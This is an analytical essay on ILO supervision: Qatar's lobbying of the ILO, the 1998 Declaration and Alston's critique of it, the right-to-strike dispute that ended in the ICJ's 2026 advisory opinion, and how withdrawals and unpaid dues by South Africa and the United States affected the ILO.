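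The case against the ILO rests mainly on a New York Times investigation, excerpted in Human Rights Voices' *In World Cup Run-Up, Qatar Successfully Pressed U.N. Agency Not to Investigate* (2023). The reporters described free travel for a labour leader and intense lobbying to prevent the inquiry. Luc Cortebeeck, a Belgian unionist who led the workers' group, told them that Qatari diplomats had organized employers and countries with Qatari business interests to oppose the inquiry. Yet Cortebeeck was chairing the Governing Body when it closed the complaint, and he called the outcome "very encouraging" at the time. Current and former staff said the ILO often treated Qatar like a paying client.

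The most serious claim is that, on the eve of the World Cup, Qatari officials asked the ILO not to say anything that could overshadow the tournament. The ILO denies softening its message at the government's request, but the reporters found that its public statements during the tournament did not mention continuing abuses. The ILO's criticism would have reached its largest audience in those weeks. Around the same time, its Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, complained of "double standards" in criticism of Qatar, according to TRENDS MENA.

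The Committee of Experts, which doesn't depend on the programme's funding, went on examining Qatar under both Conventions. But the requirement for formal annual reports to the Governing Body lapsed in 2021, the year before the World Cup. The ILO kept publishing progress reports, but the Governing Body, which had closed the complaint, no longer had a fixed date on which to ask whether Qatar had done what it agreed to do.

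The money creates a conflict of interest even if nobody at the ILO acted improperly. The ILO has to pay for a Commission, while closing the complaint against Qatar brought in about thirty times the estimated cost of the Commission on Nicaragua. The access was probably worth having, since Qatar could have rejected a Commission's report, as Venezuela did. But the ILO could have kept most of that access on safer terms, with money from a fund that several governments paid into and annual reports to the Governing Body until well after the World Cup.

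## The 1998 Declaration and supervision by promotion

In Qatar the ILO settled a complaint by starting a cooperation programme. The Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work, which the Conference adopted in 1998, applies a similar approach to every member. Governments report to the ILO, which offers help, but nobody rules on whether a state has failed in its duty.

The Declaration grew out of a dispute about trade. In the 1990s the United States and some European governments wanted the new World Trade Organization (WTO) to let its members act against countries that violated basic labour rights. Many developing countries suspected that this "social clause" would be an excuse to keep out their cheap goods. The Declaration was a compromise that passed by 273 votes to none, with 43 abstentions. SUNS (1998), a Geneva trade bulletin, reported that several developing countries explained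 they had voted for it to avoid giving the United States a reason to raise labour standards at the WTO. The American labour secretary, Alexis Herman, by contrast, said in a statement reproduced in the Congressional Record (1998) that the Declaration showed that trade and labour concerns could be "mutually supportive".

### What every member owes

The Declaration (ILO, 1998) requires all members to "respect, promote and realize" principles on four subjects, even if they have not ratified the Conventions on those subjects: union rights and collective bargaining, forced labour, child labour, and discrimination. The Committee on Freedom of Association had long treated respect for union rights as a duty of membership, and the Declaration extended that idea to the other three subjects. The Conference added a safe and healthy working environment in 2022.

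The duty is much less specific than the duties in a Convention. Convention No. 138, for example, normally sets the minimum working age at 15, whereas the Declaration calls for "the effective abolition of child labour" and gives no age. The Declaration is also a Conference resolution, not a treaty. *The Recognition of Occupational Safety and Health as a Fundamental Principle* (Politakis 2022), written by the ILO's legal adviser, describes it as non-binding, so any obligation has to rest on membership itself.

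### How the follow-up works

Governments that have not ratified all the fundamental Conventions report each year on relevant changes in their law and practice. These reports replaced a four-yearly review that the Governing Body introduced in 1995. Unions and employers can comment on the reports. The Office compiles them, a group of experts may write an introduction, and the Governing Body reviews them.

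Under the original rules, the Director-General also wrote a global report each year on one of the four subjects, covering states whether or not they had ratified. The Conference discussed it, and the Governing Body then set priorities for four years of technical cooperation on that subject. Since 2010, a single report has covered all the subjects.

The reports are supposed to show where the ILO's advice, training and money would be most useful. The ILO must also look for outside funds and encourage other international organizations to help.

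The follow-up is "strictly promotional". Nobody can use it to bring a complaint, and it may not examine specific situations that fall to the supervisory bodies. Members also may not use the Declaration for protectionist purposes or to question a country's comparative advantage, which for many developing countries meant low wages. The Third World Network reported that Juan Somavia, who became Director-General in 1999, told that year's Conference that there could be "no conditionality attached to it".

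Little may follow from a report, as in the United States, which has ratified few of the fundamental Conventions. In its first report on union rights, the government acknowledged that parts of its system did not fully protect every employee's right to organize and bargain. This was more candid than what many governments tell the Committee of Experts, perhaps because the admission carried no risk. Congress has not substantially changed the main law on private-sector unions since.

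### Did principles displace rights?

Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer, published the best-known criticism in 2004. In the reprinted version, *‘Core Labour Standards’ and the Transformation of the International Labour Rights Regime* (Alston 2006), he objected that the new approach relied too much on principles and voluntary action, separated the principles from the Conventions that defined them, and let too many outside bodies apply them without being accountable to anyone. Brian Langille, a Canadian labour lawyer, and Francis Maupain, a former ILO legal adviser who had helped to prepare the Declaration, replied in 2005.

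Alston feared that soft principles would replace enforceable rights. Langille replied that the older system had also been largely voluntary, because a state could avoid most of it by not ratifying. Maupain saw the Declaration as an addition to the existing system, because it left the supervisory bodies in place and put a duty on states that had not ratified the Conventions.

The supervisory record since 1998 mostly supports Maupain. All three uses of Article 33 came after the Declaration. The Governing Body has set up five Commissions of Inquiry since June 1998 (on Belarus, Zimbabwe, Venezuela, Myanmar and Nicaragua), compared with ten in the previous 37 years. The rate is somewhat lower, but there are too few Commissions to read much into the difference.

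Displacement could have happened less visibly, with attention and money moving away from the ILO's other Conventions. Alston and Heenan warned that the Declaration might shrink international labour law. The Declaration's list omits wages, working hours and social security, so a government or company can claim to respect core labour standards while paying very little. Judging how far this has happened would require tracking ratifications, ILO spending and enforcement for the Conventions outside the list, not just the fundamental ones.

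### Are the principles too vague?

Alston thought that principles detached from the Conventions were effectively undefined. The Declaration only partly supports this view, because it describes the principles as the subject of the fundamental Conventions. Most observers soon equated the principles with the Conventions, according to the National Academies' *Monitoring International Labor Standards* (2003).

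Courts and panels can also define the principles in more detail. A trade agreement between the EU and South Korea repeats the duty to respect, promote and realize the principles. When the EU accused Korea of breaking it, the panel essentially adopted the meanings developed by the Committee of Experts and the Committee on Freedom of Association, as Politakis recounts. A vague principle so took on much of the content of Conventions that Korea had not yet ratified.

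Alston's point is stronger for company codes. *Human Rights at Work*, a law journal article, found that codes of conduct and auditing bodies use wording identical or similar to the Declaration's. But when a company promises to respect freedom of association in a country that bans independent unions, the company or an auditor it pays decides what the promise means, and no ILO body checks that decision.

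### Why these subjects?

Critics also objected that the Declaration divided labour standards into first and second class. Defenders replied that the four subjects belonged together because they were "enabling rights". A worker who is free to leave, to organize and to bargain can go on to win better pay or shorter hours, and the state need not fix those outcomes in advance. Langille used a version of this argument.

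The theory of enabling rights explains the choice of union rights and forced labour well. It explains safety less well, because safety is mainly an outcome that workers want, and the Conference added it in 2022 without much argument over the theory. Politakis concludes that the idea of a closed list of enabling rights has lost most of its relevance. The addition of safety weakens the defenders' reason for stopping at four subjects, but it also shows that the Conference can make a subject fundamental.

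Adding safety to the Declaration's list took several years. A commission on the future of work proposed it in January 2019. At that year's Conference, employers preferred to call safety "an important foundation of decent work", and the groups agreed only that it was fundamental to decent work and that the Governing Body should consider the next step soon. The pandemic delayed the discussions. In June 2022, an amendment of about half a dozen words added safety to the list. A state that had ratified all the earlier fundamental Conventions must now submit annual reports again unless it has ratified the two on safety.

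The hardest bargaining was again about trade. Developing countries worried that a longer list would add new conditions to trade agreements they had already signed. The Conference therefore stated that the amendment did not affect existing trade and investment agreements between states. Politakis considers this statement legally unnecessary, since a resolution cannot amend a treaty made outside the ILO, but politically essential.

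### Promotion without consequences

Alston's objection to voluntary compliance applies to the Declaration's follow-up procedure, since the ILO asks for a report and offers help but can't require reform or repayment. Qatar is a useful test of the Declaration because it has not ratified the two Conventions on union rights but, under the Declaration, has had a duty to respect freedom of association since at least 1998. Its ban on migrants' unions remained in place after the World Cup, and the reforms it did make followed a complaint about Conventions it had ratified.

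Promotion may still help a government that already wants to change. Such a government may find the reports and advice useful, and its successes would attract less attention than a public dispute. But where a government is unwilling, the follow-up adds little to what the Committee on Freedom of Association could already do on union rights. It added more on child labour, forced labour and discrimination, because the ILO previously had no comparable yearly review of states that had not ratified.

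### Trade agreements and company codes

The Declaration has been used more widely outside the ILO than within it. Of the 353 free trade agreements in force in late 2022, 80 referred to it expressly, according to Politakis. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative for companies, also uses it, as do the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and the World Bank's lending rules. In 1998 SUNS predicted that importing countries would use the follow-up reports to justify restrictions while denying any protectionist motive. Governments did something slightly different, writing the principles into their own agreements with separate procedures.

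In the Korean case, the panel found in January 2021 that Korean law did not adequately respect freedom of association. Korea ratified Conventions Nos 29, 87 and 98 that April, although the EU could not impose trade penalties under that part of the agreement. The timing suggests that the dispute helped, but President Moon Jae-in had promised ratification in his 2017 campaign, and parliament had amended the union law the month before the panel reported.

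The panel that heard an American case against Guatemala considered the Declaration a relevant rule of international law for interpreting the trade agreement, whereas the Korean panel held that the binding commitment in its case came from the trade agreement alone. The United States lost in 2017, largely because it had not proved that Guatemala's failures to enforce its labour law affected trade in the way the agreement required.

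These cases support Alston's complaint that outside bodies would apply the principles without a common authority. Politakis, who otherwise defends the Declaration, warns that panels unfamiliar with the ILO's case law are a long-term risk to its authority, and he wants agreements to require consultation with the ILO. Menashe also finds that outside enforcement makes governments and others more likely to apply international norms to suit their own objectives. Alston proposed that the ILO monitor how trade arrangements used its principles. The ILO now keeps a public database of labour clauses, which is a start but doesn't show how governments apply them.

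Company codes are even harder to assess, because few companies publish enough to show what changed in their suppliers' factories. *Enforcing Workers Rights in International Law* (Bueno and Landau, 2025) describes private and mixed initiatives that set and monitor labour standards but do less to enforce them. Auditors working to a buyers' code had visited factories in Rana Plaza, the building in Bangladesh that collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. The audits did not check whether the building was structurally sound.

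### What the ratifications show

Politakis counts more than 580 new ratifications of the fundamental Conventions between 1998 and 2022 and calls this "proof in itself" that criticism of the Declaration as a softening of standards was unfounded. The number is impressive, but it falls far short of proving this.

Convention No. 182, on the worst forms of child labour, accounts for 187 of them, nearly a third. The Conference adopted it in June 1999, a year after the Declaration. It became the first ILO Convention that every member had ratified when Tonga did so on 4 August 2020. Most ratifications of No. 138, the other child labour Convention, also came after the Declaration. No. 87, on union rights, rose only from about 120 ratifications in 1998 to fewer than 160 in 2022.

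The Declaration treats the subjects alike, so this difference would be hard to explain if the Declaration were the main cause. Action against child labour is much easier for governments to support, since it rarely threatens their hold on power, and donors were offering money for it. The ILO's large child labour programme began in 1992 and its campaign for ratification of the fundamental Conventions in 1995, both before the Declaration.

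Trade rules gave some governments a direct incentive to ratify. From 2005 the EU offered extra tariff cuts to developing countries that ratified a list of treaties including the fundamental Conventions. El Salvador ratified Nos 87 and 98 in 2006, when it stood to lose those benefits. The Declaration may deserve some indirect credit, because it had helped establish which Conventions counted as fundamental. But the EU asked for ratification of the Conventions themselves, which is closer to what Alston wanted than to promotion of the principles.

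### What happened to child labour

The ILO's global estimates cover children aged 5 to 17. It has produced the recent ones with UNICEF.

| Year | In child labour | Of whom in hazardous work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 246 million | 171 million |
| 2004 | 222 million | 128 million |
| 2008 | 215 million | 115 million |
| 2012 | 168 million | 85 million |
| 2016 | 152 million | 73 million |
| 2020 | 160 million | 79 million |
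| 2024 | 138 million | 54 million |

The total fell by 44 per cent while the number of children in the world grew. These estimates come from household surveys whose methods and coverage have changed, so small differences between dates mean little. The long decline is large enough to be credible, although the governments that adopted a target of ending child labour by 2025 fell far short of it.

The series starts two years after the Declaration, so it can't show whether the decline was already under way. Family incomes rose in many countries over the same period, governments abolished school fees or paid poor families to keep children in class, and farms needed fewer workers. Ratification did not guarantee a change in practice, as Uzbekistan's use of children in the cotton harvest showed.

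The 2020 estimates suggest that ratification alone does not reduce child labour. Almost every state had already ratified Convention No. 182 when the number of children in child labour rose by 8 million, mostly because of an increase in sub-Saharan Africa. Between 2020 and 2024 the number fell from 49 million to 28 million in Asia and the Pacific but stayed at about 87 million in sub-Saharan Africa. Governments in both regions had ratified the same Convention and owed the same duty under the Declaration, so the difference must come mainly from something else, such as incomes, schooling, population growth or war.

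## Who interprets a Convention: the right to strike from 2012 to the World Court

The ILO's longest dispute among governments over what a ratified Convention requires is about strikes. Convention No. 87 never mentions strikes, but the supervisory bodies have held for decades that it protects the right to strike, and have criticized many governments for restricting that right.

Under Article 37 of the ILO Constitution, members must refer any dispute about the meaning of a Convention to the International Court of Justice "for decision". They can also set up a tribunal within the ILO for quicker rulings, but they never have. The ILO asked the Court's predecessor for six opinions between 1922 and 1932, only one of them about the meaning of a Convention, and made no further request until 2023. In the meantime the Committee of Experts interpreted Conventions whenever it judged a state's compliance.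 Governments that disagreed could have asked the Court to rule, but none did.

### How strikes came under the Convention

The Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of union rights in 1952, in a case about Jamaica, then a British colony. It did not base this on Convention No. 87, a connection the Committee of Experts made in 1959, when it wrote that a ban on strikes might conflict with the Convention. By 1992 the Experts were relying firmly on Article 3, which gives unions the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes", and they considered a strike one of those activities. The Committee on Freedom of Association had tied strikes to the same article in 1977, and five Commissions of Inquiry, including the one on Poland, also held that the Convention protects the right to strike.

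In 1953 the employers' spokesman on the Committee on Freedom of Association objected that no international instrument entitled ILO bodies to judge national strike rules, according to the staff history of the dispute in the ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023). In 1986, during a hearing on Syria, East Germany's government delegate called the Experts' reading a personal interpretation and warned that states would hesitate to ratify Conventions if they could not know what they were accepting.

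The employers' group took up the argument in earnest in 1989, as communist rule in Eastern Europe was collapsing. The timing suggests that the Cold War had kept them quiet. A broad reading of Convention No. 87 had been useful against communist governments that suppressed independent unions. Once those governments fell, employers had less reason to accept a doctrine that also applied to their own countries. They told the Conference in 1990 that the issue "touched directly on employers’ interests". Their motive doesn't make the legal argument wrong.

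Employers argued that the Convention contained no right to strike, because the text did not mention one and the drafters had not meant to include one. They also argued that the Experts had a technical job, and that Article 37 reserved binding interpretation of Conventions for the Court. Workers replied that nobody can supervise a treaty without interpreting it, and that the Experts' readings stood until the Court ruled otherwise.

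Employers objected most to the level of detail. The International Organisation of Employers complained in 2014 that the Experts had built up "minutely-detailed strike law" and found 90 to 98 per cent of the restrictions they examined incompatible with the Convention. The percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Experts mostly comment on strike rules when they see a problem. But the Experts did go into detail. They told governments which workers they could forbid to strike, although the text those governments had ratified did not mention strikes.

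### A year without hearings, and a truce

In June 2012 the Conference Committee was due to discuss the Experts' new survey of the fundamental Conventions, which repeated their view on the right to strike. The employers called the Experts' comments on strikes illegitimate and refused to discuss cases that concerned Convention No. 87 or mentioned a right to strike. The employers and workers could not agree on a short list of cases, so the Committee heard no individual cases for the first time in its history. About two dozen governments therefore did not have to defend themselves in public, as they normally would have.

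In 2013 the employers asked for a caveat in the Experts' reports saying that the Experts' views had no legal authority and that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved them. The Experts answered in their 2014 report by describing their mandate. They called their opinions "non-binding" but said they had to determine what Conventions meant in order to do their work. The Governing Body welcomed this by consensus, so employers gained a clear statement that the opinions were not binding, and workers kept the Experts' power to interpret Conventions.

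In November 2014 the Governing Body put off deciding whether to take the strike question to the Court and called a meeting of the three groups for February 2015. The employers' spokesman, Jørgen Rønnest, said all parties had made important concessions, according to USCIB's *ILO Governing Body Tackles Differences Over Labor Standards*. At the February meeting, employers and workers issued a joint statement that recognized a right to take industrial action but did not derive it from Convention No. 87. The governments went further, stating that freedom of association "cannot be fully realized" without a right to strike, though they added that the right was not absolute and that national law regulated its scope.

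The truce let the hearings continue, but in exchange the Conference Committee has left strikes out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87 since 2012. It could tell a government to release jailed union leaders, but not to repeal the strike ban they had broken. Meanwhile the Experts went on criticizing strike bans in writing. So a government could receive detailed criticism of its strike law in December and then, in June, conclusions that did not mention it.

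### The vote to ask the Court

In July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to refer the dispute to the Court. Thirty-six governments supported the request, 27 of them from the EU. The employers wanted further talks and proposed that the 2024 Conference start work on a protocol to Convention No. 87 that would define the right to strike and its limits. Employers' organizations in six countries also complained that their governments had not consulted them before backing the referral, as Convention No. 144 requires. One later withdrew its complaint.

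For decades employers had argued that only the Court could settle what a Convention meant, yet they now opposed asking it. They said the Court should be a last resort, and that judges could not resolve a matter so closely tied to each country's system of industrial relations. This position is coherent, but by then the groups had negotiated for more than ten years without success. The workers' spokesperson said consensus was impossible when the two positions excluded each other.

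On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted to ask the Court whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The vote was 33 to 21, with 2 abstentions, according to the ILO's *Introductory Note* to the documents it sent the Court. If all the workers voted in favour and all the employers against, governments favoured the referral by 19 to 7. The next day the Governing Body declined to put the employers' proposal on the 2024 agenda and said it would consider follow-up after receiving the opinion.

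The workers had first proposed a second question, on whether the Experts had the authority to find a right to strike in the Convention and to specify its limits. The Governing Body left that question out of its final request. The Court later refused to restore it, saying it should not substitute its judgment for the Governing Body's.

### Who took part

The Court let employers' and workers' organizations take part alongside states because of the ILO's tripartite structure. In October 2025 it heard 18 countries and five organizations, and most participants favoured the right to strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations’ top court says right to strike is protected* (2026).

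Although the United States has not ratified the Convention, it asked in 2024 to take part and filed a written statement and written comments. On 8 September 2025, four weeks before the hearings and under a new administration, it withdrew both and asked the Court not to publish them. The United Kingdom had withdrawn its written statement in October 2024, three months after a change of government, but spoke at the hearings.

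### The opinion of 21 May 2026

The Court interpreted the Convention under the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which it also applies to older treaties because it regards them as customary law. Judges start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider any later agreement or practice that shows how the parties understand the treaty, and other rules of international law that apply between them. They can use drafting records and similar materials only to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the other steps leave the text ambiguous or produce an absurd result.

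Some participants wanted the Court to give the drafting records special weight, because employers and workers had helped to negotiate ILO Conventions. The Court refused, which weakened the employers' case because the drafting records were their best evidence.

The Court began with the ordinary meaning of the Convention. It accepted that the text does not mention strikes, but held that silence alone does not exclude a subject. Article 10 defines a workers' organization as one that exists "for furthering and defending the interests of workers", and Article 3 lets such organizations decide on their own activities. A strike is a stoppage or slowdown that workers use to press demands or express grievances, so it is "capable of falling within" the word "activities". The Convention requires unions to respect the law of the land and lets states decide how far the rights extend to the army and police,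 but neither limit excludes strikes.

The Court concluded that protecting strikes fits the Convention's object and purpose. The Convention protects freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions, and the Court noted that strikes are one of the main tools workers use to improve them.

State practice counts at this stage only if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. A significant majority of the states that have ratified the Convention had accepted the supervisory bodies' view. Others had disputed it over the years, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed it in the case. The Court therefore held that practice did not establish such agreement.

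Two UN human rights covenants of 1966 refer to Convention No. 87. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights expressly protects the right to strike, within national law. The covenant on civil and political rights protects freedom of association, and for more than 25 years its monitoring committee has taken this to include strikes. Only eight of the states bound by Convention No. 87 are outside the first covenant, and only seven are outside the second. Four (the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia) have joined neither. The Court found that none of these four had objected to the right to strike in their statements to the ILO's supervisory bodies. From all this it inferred a common understanding that freedom of association includes strikes.

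This inference is probably the weakest step. The Court had just held that open objections ruled out agreement through practice, but then found a common understanding among the same states because most had joined other treaties. The economic and social covenant also lists the right to strike separately from the right to form unions, which may suggest its drafters did not think one included the other. The committee that monitors the civil and political covenant reasoned this way in a Canadian case in 1986, but later changed its position. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, accepts the Court's answer but questions how it dealt with treaty interpretation and state consent.

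Having reached its answer, the Court checked it against other material. It found the drafting history inconclusive. It counted the practice that had fallen short of agreement as confirmation, because that practice still showed what most parties thought. Regional treaties and courts in Africa, the Arab world, Europe and the Americas supported the same answer.

The Court also held that it may give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, though it has no obligation to follow those views. It had used the same phrase in 2010 about the UN Human Rights Committee, which consists of independent experts. The ILO's bodies are more varied, and employers sit on one of them, but the Court reasoned that they do a similar job of monitoring a treaty.

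The judges agreed unanimously to answer the question, and they answered yes by ten votes to four, with Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud voting against. Peter Tomka argued that the Convention protects the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organizations but not particular forms of collective economic action, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). Xue Hanqin called the ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation" and thought the Court should have focused on the text and the drafting history.

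### The employers' best argument

Calling the drafting history "inconclusive" understates the employers' case. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor proposed that the ILO consider how far states recognized and protected the right to strike. When the UN's Economic and Social Council referred the subject of union rights to the ILO, it did not include that question. The Office then sent governments a questionnaire, and reported in 1948 that several of them thought the planned treaty covered only freedom of association, not the right to strike. The Office said this view seemed justified. It left strikes out of the draft, expecting the Conference to deal with them under a separate item on conciliation and arbitration.

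Delegates who read that report before voting could reasonably have believed they were not adopting a right to strike. If a treaty binds states because they consented to it, it seems odd to find in it a right that the secretariat had told them it did not contain.

The Court replied that the questionnaire had raised strikes only in relation to public officials. Governments were asked whether the Convention should make clear that giving officials the right to organize did not settle whether they could strike. Most answered only that question, and only a few, such as the Netherlands and Norway, commented on strikes in general. On this reading, the drafters postponed the issue and did not decide that the Convention excluded strikes.

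Both readings fit the drafting record, and the Court itself thought the drafters had left the question open. The outcome therefore depended on whether the text was ambiguous, because drafting records can settle a treaty's meaning only if it is. The Court found no ambiguity, partly because strikes were "capable of" being activities, but that phrase describes a possible meaning rather than a clear one. A judge who thought the word "activities" ambiguous could have turned to the records and, like Xue, reached the opposite conclusion.

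The argument from consent is weaker for states that ratified late. About 120 states had ratified Convention No. 87 by 1998, and 158 have now done so. By the time the later states joined, the Experts had been stating plainly for years that the Convention covered strikes. These states could have stayed out, as the United States, China, India and Brazil did, though nobody knows how many governments stayed out because of the Experts' view. The argument is much stronger for states that ratified in the 1950s, before the Experts had developed that view.

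The employers' own conduct also counts against them. Employer members sit on the Committee on Freedom of Association, which normally decides by consensus. In 1998 that Committee described the right to strike as an intrinsic corollary of the right to organize protected by Convention No. 87. Employers can answer that the Committee's members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for the group, but it is hard to present the reading as the Experts' invention when a tripartite body has repeated it for decades.

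### What the Court left open

The Court made no finding on the content or scope of the right to strike, or on the conditions for using it. Mondaq's *International Court Confirms A “Right To Strike” But Leaves Open Key Questions* lists unsettled questions, including who may strike, whether the right covers political or solidarity strikes, and who decides. Employers cared most about these issues. Mondaq's *International Court Of Justice Recognizes The Right To Strike* explains that they have long wanted national law to settle such matters. They can now accept that the Convention protects some right to strike and still dispute nearly every specific criticism the Experts make of a strike law.

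The opinion strengthens the Experts' position, even though the Court did not rule on their powers, because it is harder for a government to dismiss a body whose views deserve "great weight" from the Court. But the Court relied on views that several ILO bodies had shared for decades, so a new and detailed rule from the Experts alone would probably carry less weight.

Advisory opinions do not normally bind anyone. Whether this one is binding within the ILO is less clear, because the Governing Body's resolution stressed that Article 37 refers disputes to the Court "for decision". Employers would also find it awkward to call the opinion mere advice after arguing for years that only the Court could give a binding interpretation. Neither point obliges a national court to apply the opinion. The labour lawyer Paul van der Heijden told the Associated Press that it would be important to workers "when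 you go to court", which seems right.

Unions have begun to use the World Court's opinion to lobby for changes in the law. The day after the opinion, the Canadian Labour Congress cited it in *Canada's unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling* (2026), while warning against weakening the Canada Labour Code. Canadian courts already recognize a constitutional right to strike, so the opinion may add little there.

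The Philippine coalition Nagkaisa has asked Congress to ban dismissals, blacklisting and damages claims against peaceful strikers, according to the Daily Tribune's *Labor group seeks stronger protection for striking workers* (2026). The request followed a Supreme Court judgment rejecting a sugar company's claim for 64.76 million pesos from its workers' union over a 14-day strike. Nagkaisa's president, Sonny Matula, welcomed the result but said that the cost of defending such a case could still deter workers from voting to strike. Neither a general right to strike nor the World Court's opinion settles whether a company may bring such a claim.

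### The Governing Body in November 2026

After the opinion, the ILO said the Governing Body was expected to consider it and any follow-up in November 2026. At that session, the Governing Body re-elected the Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, on 16 November. Employers used the occasion to ask for a "balanced and impartial" organization, according to ABC Color's *Empleadores y sindicatos piden a director reelecto de OIT ayudarles a capear* (2026). News coverage focused on the election and the closing of Guatemala's complaint, and it remains unclear what, if anything, the Governing Body decided about strikes.

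It could ask the Conference to draft a protocol on the scope of the right, as employers proposed in 2023. It could also refer the Experts' powers to the Court as a separate question, or leave the Experts to continue as before. A protocol would give governments, employers and workers a vote on the details, which the Experts' comments do not. But it would take years and bind only the states that ratified it.

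An earlier sign of whether the opinion has changed anything will come when the Conference Committee next questions a government about a strike ban under Convention No. 87, and the employers have to decide whether the conclusions may mention the ban. The Committee met less than two weeks after the opinion and said nothing about Philippine strike law, but that was a poor test because the case concerned Convention No. 98.

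## Leaving the ILO and withholding its money

A government that is tired of the ILO's criticism can leave, or stay and stop paying its dues. Apartheid South Africa left in the 1960s and the United States in 1977, and both came back. The United States is now in its third year of paying no dues while keeping its seat. These cases help test the common suspicion that the ILO is lenient with governments because it fears losing members or money.

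### What a departing state still owes

Withdrawal takes effect two years after the Director-General receives notice, and only if the state has by then paid everything it owes. The state stays bound by the Conventions it has ratified, but these duties are hard to police once it has gone. A former member sends no delegates to the Conference, so its unions lose their delegate. If those unions complain about union rights, the case must go through the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the government can refuse to cooperate.

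Coming back is easier. A member of the UN only has to write to the Director-General accepting the obligations of the ILO Constitution.

A member can withhold money without notice, and if it loses its vote over arrears, it keeps its seat and can still speak. A government that mainly wants to put pressure on the ILO therefore has good reason to stay and not pay, since leaving formally would require it to pay what it owes.

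### South Africa outside the ILO

South Africa was a founding member of the ILO. In 1961 the Conference called for it to withdraw because of apartheid, and in 1963 African delegates walked out in protest at its presence. The government gave notice of withdrawal in March 1964, four months before the Conference unanimously adopted its best-known condemnation of apartheid, a declaration. South Africa's membership ended in March 1966. The duties that continued after it left meant little, because it had ratified none of the main Conventions on forced labour, union rights or discrimination.

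For the next quarter century, the Director-General reported to the Conference every year on apartheid, and the ILO trained members of the liberation movements. But the ILO had no official in South Africa and could not question its government.

The changes in South African labour law during those years began with strikes. In early 1973 tens of thousands of black workers, who had no legally recognized unions, stopped work in and around Durban. The government appointed its own commission in 1977, and in 1979 it allowed African workers to join registered unions. It probably hoped that registration would make the unions easier to control, but they grew quickly, and in 1985 many of them formed a federation, COSATU.

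In 1988 Parliament amended the Labour Relations Act to make it easier for employers to sue unions over strikes. COSATU answered with a mass stay-away from work and a complaint to the ILO. The complaint went to the Fact-Finding and Conciliation Commission, but the government did not consent to an investigation until 1991. By then it had released Nelson Mandela and agreed with COSATU and the main employers' body to undo the disputed amendments, so the unions had largely won the dispute before the Commission arrived.

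Its 1992 report dealt with the remaining gaps in the law, which still excluded farm workers, domestic workers and most public employees and gave strikers little protection against dismissal. Parliament extended bargaining rights to public employees and farm workers in 1993. South Africa rejoined the ILO in May 1994, a month after its first democratic election. The Labour Relations Act of 1995, which a team of local lawyers drafted with advice from ILO experts, covered nearly all employees and barred employers from dismissing workers for joining a lawful strike. One of the Act's stated purposes is compliance with South Africa's ILO obligations.

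The ILO's influence on the text of the new law is unusually easy to see, but its effect on practice is less clear. Unions had roughly three million members by the early 1990s, several times the number in 1979, according to their registration returns, and nearly all of that growth came before the Commission's report. Other pressures were also far stronger than the ILO's. Foreign banks refused to renew loans in 1985, the United States imposed broad sanctions in 1986, and the townships were in revolt for much of the decade. The Act is still in force after more than 30 years, though it did not stop police from killing 34 striking miners at Marikana in 2012.

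The ILO's isolation of South Africa seems to have been a minor cause of the end of apartheid's labour laws. The government made its largest concession to black unions while it was outside the organization, and those unions could stop factories by striking. Isolation plausibly helped by denying the government legitimacy and giving the unions allies and money abroad, but this effect is hard to measure. The ILO's technical work mattered most once the government, and then its successor, wanted a law that outsiders would accept.

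### The United States leaves and returns, 1975 to 1980

American complaints had been building for years. In 1970 Congress held back dues after the ILO appointed a Soviet official as an assistant director-general. In 1974 the Conference condemned Israel's treatment of Arab workers in the occupied territories without an investigation. The same year, its Committee on the Application of Standards criticized the Soviet Union over forced labour, but the Conference failed to adopt the committee's report because too few delegates voted. In June 1975 the Conference admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer.

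Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, gave notice that November. His letter complained that employer and worker delegates from communist states were not independent of their governments. It also accused the ILO of condemning abuses in some countries while ignoring them in others, condemning states without due process, and spending too much time on political disputes unrelated to labour. The AFL-CIO pressed hard for withdrawal. European allies asked President Carter to keep the United States in the ILO, but it left in November 1977.

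The United States had paid a quarter of the ILO's budget. The ILO had known for two years that it might lose this money, and on what date. It cut its spending by about a fifth and abolished more than 200 posts, while some governments made extra contributions.

The ILO changed in some ways while the United States was away. In 1978 a new resolution against Israel failed at the Conference, and the Director-General began sending missions to the occupied territories to report on workers' conditions, so that there was at least an inquiry before any judgement. The Conference introduced secret ballots, so that delegates could vote against their government's position with less risk. The supervisory bodies took up cases against Czechoslovakia, over the dismissal of dissidents, and against the Soviet Union, over the detention of people who had tried to start an independent union. Carter cited progress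 of this kind when the United States rejoined in February 1980.

The ILO did not meet the first grievance, and communist governments went on choosing compliant employer and worker delegates. It is also unclear whether the changes caused the United States to return, since the Carter administration had been divided about leaving and George Meany, the union leader who had pushed hardest for it, had retired a few months earlier. But this is the clearest case of a large contributor leaving to change the ILO, and it wanted the ILO's supervision to criticize its rivals more. The ILO was investigating Poland within four years of the return.

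### The dues that stopped in 2024

In the present dispute, the United States has not set a date for leaving the ILO. It last paid its compulsory dues, which are 22 per cent of the regular budget, in 2023. In early 2025 it also stopped its voluntary funding for ILO projects, according to El Financiero's *Organización Internacional del Trabajo ‘ventila’ a EU y le exige liquidar adeudos* (2026). The ILO closed about 50 projects and laid off around 200 people.

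By 29 May 2026 the United States owed the ILO 257 million Swiss francs. According to ABC Color's *La dirección de la OIT pide que se autorice un recorte* (2026), about 173.5 million of that was for 2024 and 2025 and the rest was for 2026. The 173.5 million appears to be two full years' dues, so under the text of the Constitution the United States should have lost its vote in January 2026. It is unclear whether it did. All 56 votes were cast in the November election for Director-General, so either the United States voted or another government voted in its place.

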